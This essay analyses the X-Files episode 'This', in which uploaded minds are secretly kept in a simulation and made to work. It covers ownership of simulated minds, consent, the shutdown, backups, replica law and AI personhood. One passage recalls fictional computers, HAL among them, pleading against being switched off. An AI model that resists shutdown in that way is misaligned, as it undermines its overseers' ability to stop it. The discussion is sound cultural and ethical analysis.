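Easy copying also makes workers disposable. An employer could delete a mind and immediately replace it with a newer one, and Shulman and Bostrom worry that this would lead to vast numbers of very short lives. Price could delete the Langly who knows and start an earlier one who doesn't, though she doesn't seem to have thought of that either.

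### "San Junipero"

Several reviewers compared Langly's heaven to "San Junipero", a 2016 episode of *Black Mirror* written by Charlie Brooker. In it, elderly and dying people visit a simulated seaside town where they are young again, and can arrange to live there permanently after death. Yorkie, who has been paralysed since a car crash at 21, is eager to move in. Kelly, who falls in love with her there, plans to die without uploading because her late husband refused to. The residents know where they are, and nobody puts them to work. Yorkie tells Kelly it isn't a trap, because anyone can remove themselves whenever they like.

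The technology in "San Junipero" is much the same as Price's, but almost none of Langly's complaints apply, so Kelly can worry instead about whether she wants to live forever at all. Den of Geek described "This" as turning the same rough concept into "a form of digital slavery". The *Black Mirror* preview called the episode a "dark reflection" of "San Junipero" and said it was a shame that Morgan didn't explore the idea further. Frame Rated said the episode had no unique twist and that *Black Mirror* had covered the electronic afterlife with far more depth and emotional impact.

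"San Junipero" does seem to have more depth, since it spends an hour on two people making up their minds, while Langly gets a speech in a bar. The forced labour is a twist on "San Junipero", but *Black Mirror* had already used that idea too. In "White Christmas" (2014), a technician copies a woman's mind to run her smart home. When the copy refuses, he speeds up her time so that she lives through six months with nothing to do, after which she begs for work. The scene takes a few minutes and shows more clearly than anything in "This" what an owner could do to an upload who refuses to work.

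Player.One's reviewer was more interested in the doughnuts, reading Langly's heaven as satire and asking sarcastically what sort of twisted future would treat "broad consumer choice as sufficient compensation for never-ending wage labor". The joke works, although ordinary employees can resign and spend their wages elsewhere. Langly is more like a miner paid in tokens that only the company shop accepts, except that the goods in his shop cost the company almost nothing.

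## Who owns and controls a simulated mind

Owning an uploaded mind involves four powers: to copy it, to run it (which includes pausing it and choosing its surroundings), to use its work, and to delete it. Different people could hold these powers. For instance, a hospice could run uploads of its dead patients without any claim to their ideas, and a publisher could own an uploaded novelist's next book without being allowed to copy the novelist. In the episode, Price's group holds all four powers over every upload, so Price can switch Minsky off whenever she likes and keep everything he works out.

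| Power | Price's group | Langly's upload | Hamby, while alive | Ordinary phone users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To copy | Yes, by scan, phone and backup | No | Agreed to a scan | No, and they don't know it happens |
| To run | Yes | No | No, though her contract set the start at her death | No |
| To use the work | Yes | No | No, though she expected to continue her own | No |
| To delete | Yes | No, so he begs Mulder | No | No |

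A living person has most of these powers simply by having a body. An employee, for example, can think without anyone's permission and can physically stop working. An upload can think only if somebody supplies a computer to run it, so in practice whoever has access to that computer holds these powers.

### What Langly and Hamby signed

According to Chris B, Langly and Hamby agreed in the contract to live out their natural lives and then continue their work after death. So Langly had accepted some kind of job, and his complaint is about what it turned out to be. Hamby takes Langly's call to Mulder as evidence that the company lied to them, presumably because Langly would have had no reason to call if he had got what he signed up for. The call is thin evidence, but Langly confirms in the bar that the company lied.

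Consent to one thing doesn't cover something quite different that the other side kept quiet about. Langly also seems an unlikely customer for Price. Eat the Corn finds it weird that such a paranoid opponent of power would collaborate willingly, and *The X-Files recap* recalls that in his last episode Langly admired the singer Joey Ramone for never selling out. The simplest explanation is that Langly didn't know who he was dealing with.

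Even if the company had been honest and Langly had agreed in writing to design spacecraft for a secret elite for ever, the contract shouldn't bind the upload. If the upload is a new person, he never signed it. If he is Langly, he can change his mind and leave, as anyone can quit a job. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that in effect made it a crime for labourers to take an advance and then quit.

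Price could reply that people sometimes bind their future selves for good reasons. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him when he begged for release. But Ulysses did it for his own benefit, and the sailors untied him once the ship had passed the Sirens.

### "You could not use your phone"

Price copies people's minds through their phone calls without their consent. When Mulder objects that people have no choice, she answers, "Sure you do. You could not use your phone." Player.One sums up her position as "you can't opt out of the future".

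David Hume answered a similar argument in his essay "Of the Original Contract" (1748). Other philosophers had claimed that people consent to their government by staying in the country. Hume replied that, by the same reasoning, a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard, even though he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

Price's phone users are worse off than the man on the ship, who can at least see the water. "No one's even aware we're doing it," she tells Mulder. People who don't know that their phones are copying them can't refuse to be copied. A few may give up their phones for other reasons, but that doesn't count as refusing.

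If Price announced the scheme tomorrow, people could refuse, but most of them would give up a great deal by doing so. *In season 11, The X-Files is slowly moving closer to Black Mirror* calls this a convenience trap and notes that even the famously paranoid Mulder still uses a phone and a laptop. Eat the Corn describes life outside the system as nearly impossible to imagine, although the Cigarette Smoking Man once managed to live that way.

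### The case for Price

Price tells Mulder that all human life and most animal life is about to be "burned to the ground", and that her purpose is "to advance life, not end it". If her prediction is right, her secret copying seems much easier to defend. Doctors treat unconscious patients in an emergency without waiting for permission, because most patients would want it and there is no time to ask. Copying a mind by phone is painless and leaves the original unchanged, so it would be odd to object to it if everyone on Earth were about to die.

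This justifies only the copying. Price also needs a reason to force the uploads to work, and her best one is probably the comparison with conscription. Countries at risk of destruction have forced people to fight, and many of those people thought it fair. But conscripts know there is a war, and Price did not tell Minsky that the Earth was ending. If she had told him and asked for his help, he would quite possibly have agreed. He might also have asked who would get a seat on the spacecraft, which gives her a good reason to avoid telling him.

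Her group also shares some of the blame for the emergency. The *Black Mirror* preview explains that the group has alien technology that could have ended the use of fossil fuels and stopped the environmental damage that the Cigarette Smoking Man uses to justify wiping out humanity. The group kept the technology to itself. It is also unclear whether the plan would save anyone for long. WhatCulture asks who would update the simulation's firmware once no humans were left.

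### Files that belong to everyone

According to Eat the Corn, the NSA lobbied for Purlieu, Price's contractor, to digitise the X-files so that intelligence agencies could rediscover old government programmes on subjects such as telekinesis. Mulder is upset to find that the files are no longer his and Scully's. Skinner tells him that what is in them "belongs to everyone" and that this is "the point of them".

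Skinner has a point, since Mulder has spent his career demanding that the government share its secrets. But "everyone" here means intelligence agencies with classified access. The contractor can also delete files, and Den of Geek notes that the contractor removed those on Langly and Titanpointe.

A simulated mind that belonged to everyone would be worse off than Langly, who has only one owner, Price, to escape from. The short story "Lena" (2021), by qntm, is written as an encyclopedia article about the first successful brain scan. Courts rule that the man in the scan has no right to control it, and people all over the world copy the file and put it to work.

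### The shutdown

Langly asks the agents to destroy the simulation, and Scully shuts it down. Nobody asks Minsky, Jobs, Crichton or Hamby whether they want it shut down. By the company's rule, Hamby's upload should have woken when the assassin shot her. She had waited years to join Langly and may have had very little time with him before Scully reached the servers.

On a science fiction forum, a viewer called ctg asked whether Langly had murdered all the other minds. According to ctg, Price suggests that they are thriving. The same post compares Langly to the Dixie Flatline, a dead hacker in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) who survives as a recording and is miserable. The Flatline asks the hero to erase him when their job is done, which is fairly easy to grant because it affects nobody else. Langly's request would also end all the other minds, who don't know he is speaking for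 them.

Langly has some justification for not consulting the other captives. They can't ask for help because they don't know they need it, and he is the only one who can describe their situation. Polling them would have alerted Price. If Scully had left the machines running, the captives might have worked for Price's group for centuries, on a plan to abandon everyone else on Earth.

But if a living prisoner in a work camp smuggled out a letter begging the air force to bomb the camp, the air force should look for another way to free the prisoners, even if everything in the letter were true. Most of the prisoners in Price's camp are also enjoying themselves, so they have more to lose than prisoners in an ordinary camp. Being deceived about your life is a serious wrong, but it doesn't mean you would be better off dead.

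The agents may have had another option. Sage points out that it wasn't smart for both agents to leave the building to fetch help, since one could have stayed with Price. If the FBI had obtained the servers, it could have restarted the simulation, told everyone in it the truth and asked what each person wanted. Scully had to act quickly in a building full of armed guards, so it would have been reasonable to stop the machines before asking them, provided that she could start the machines again.

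Accounts differ on how Scully stops the simulation. Chris B writes that she destroys the mainframe, while the fan wiki page *This* has her turn the simulation off. A computer that has saved its state can resume where it stopped, so switching it off might be more like anaesthetising the uploads than killing them. Destroying it would kill them unless a copy existed elsewhere.

Mulder had already destroyed a thinking machine in "Ghost in the Machine" (1993). Goody and Mackay describe how the computer, which runs an office building, stutters "don't do this Brad" to its creator while Mulder kills it with a virus. They trace the scene to *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL pleads for its life as an astronaut disconnects it. "This" borrows from the same film. Eat the Corn notes that a flat-blade screwdriver can shut down the servers and that the lights then turn red. Unlike HAL, the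 uploads have no chance to plead, and the only one the agents have heard from wanted the servers shut down.

### What a backup changes

Suppose Price's staff save the whole simulation every Sunday at midnight, and Scully shuts it down at noon on Thursday. When the staff restart it from the backup, no one inside remembers the last three and a half days. That is a real loss, especially for anyone whose life changed in that time, but it is closer to a short spell of amnesia than to death.

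If nobody ever restarted the backup, the shutdown would be as final for Minsky as any other death. So how much harm Scully did depends partly on what Price's group did afterwards, which Scully couldn't know.

The last scene suggests that the group quickly restarted the simulation from a recent save. Langly still knows that he is a prisoner and still wants to get out. A save from before he worked out the truth would have made him happy there again, unless he worked it out a second time.

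The backup also means the shutdown frees nobody. Price's group loses a few days of research and has to move some equipment, but it can still copy the uploads, run them, use their work and delete them. Eat the Corn remarks that anyone who works with digital files would have expected a backup. The group may even have more control than before. The wiki page takes the assassin's appearance on Mulder's phone to mean that he is now inside the simulation, where he can silence Langly. Hamby should be there too, but she won't recognise him as the man who killed her if her scan dates from when she signed the contract.

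Langly's final request is therefore much graver than his first. If Mulder destroyed the last copy, nobody could restart the uploads or ask them anything. Stealing it would be better, because the agents could then run the simulation themselves and let each person inside decide.

### What present law covers

No court has had to decide who owns an upload. The nearest rules concern digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made imitations of people. A California law passed in September 2024 and in force since January 2025 requires anyone who uses a replica of a dead celebrity in a film or recording without the rights holders' consent to pay at least $10,000. The protection lasts for 70 years after death, with exceptions for uses such as news and parody. But the law covers only voice and visual likeness, so Jobs's heirs might have a case if Price used his face to sell phones, but not if she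 had his mind design a spacecraft. Langly might not be covered, because the law applies only to people whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value when they died.

A companion law on contracts comes closer to Hamby's complaint. It cancels a clause that lets a replica do work the person would otherwise have done, if the clause doesn't reasonably describe the intended uses and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union. This law also applies only to replicas of voice and likeness. Later measures have a similar scope. In April 2025, members of Congress reintroduced the NO FAKES Act, which would create a national right over one's voice and likeness that could continue after death. In December 2025, New York passed a law requiring the consent of heirs or executors for commercial uses of a dead person's name, image or likeness.

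Living phone users have somewhat better protection, at least in Europe. Under the European Union's data protection regulation, consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and Price's version of consent meets none of these conditions. But the regulation doesn't cover the dead, so its protection ends at about the time an upload would start, although member states can add their own rules.

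### Could an upload be a legal person?

For Langly to sue Price himself, a court would have to treat him as a legal person, someone who can hold rights and bring a case. The US constitution's ban on slavery doesn't define who counts as a slave, but in 2012 a federal judge dismissed a case brought by the animal rights group PETA on behalf of five captive orcas because the ban protects only persons. Price's lawyers would presumably make the same argument about Langly. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws denying legal personhood to artificial intelligence. Nobody has tested whether a copied human mind would count as artificial intelligence under those laws.

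Pope Leo XIV objects to such personhood for a different reason. On 30 October 2026, he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility ("Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development", Catholic World News, October 2026). This has happened with companies, which are also legal persons. Their owners have often used them to avoid paying for the harm they caused. If Langly were a legal person and one of his designs killed a crew, Price could try to shift the liability to him.

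But Langly's personhood wouldn't have to free Price from responsibility. Employers are generally liable for the harm their employees do at work, even though employees are persons. In "AI Rights for Human Safety" (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue for giving some future AI systems rights to make contracts, hold property and sue. They think such systems would then have more to gain from dealing peacefully with people. The right to sue would matter most for Langly. It would make Price answerable to him as well, so his personhood would add to human responsibility. The Pope's worry seems stronger for an AI system that acts on a company's behalf than for a captive who wants to sue the company.

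### What became of the backup

Sage gave about even odds that the series would drop the storyline, which it did. The wiki page lists "This" as Langly's last appearance. In the season's final episode, which aired ten weeks later, Mulder kills Price's partner, Mr. Y, and Scully's son William uses his psychic powers to blow up Price and her soldiers. Viewers do not learn from the episode who controls the simulation after that.

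Marvin Minsky returns in a picture in the season's seventh episode, "Rm9sbG9eZX.Jz". Goody and Mackay mention that Mulder has to prove he is human by completing an image test on his phone, and the test uses the picture. The episode is about smart devices that turn against the agents and has nothing to do with uploads.

Ryan Coogler, the director of *Black Panther* and *Sinners*, is making a new version of *The X-Files*. Gooden (2026), in *Hulu Officially Orders Ryan Coogler's THE X-FILES to Series*, reported on 13 October that Hulu had ordered a full series after seeing the pilot. Danielle Deadwyler and Himesh Patel play two new agents who join a long-closed division for unexplained cases. The series still had no premiere date on 24 October, according to Bria (2026), in *Why Original X-Files Creator Chris Carter Didn't Read Ryan Coogler's Reboot*.

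The new series may well involve AI. Eat the Corn's *Mark Snow*, a page of notes on recent interviews, reports that Carter asked Coogler whether he had anything like the old mythology, and Coogler answered AI, "in some fashion". This is second-hand, and Carter has chosen not to read the script. But Dean Haglund, who played Langly, had said something similar about two and a half years earlier. Eat the Corn advised scepticism about that rumour, partly because an AI story would conveniently give Langly a role. After Carter's remark, the site's coverage became more hopeful and raised the possibility that Langly's simulation might return. Coogler may not make that decision, since Eat the Corn also reports that he is moving to Netflix and that Jennifer Yale will run the series.
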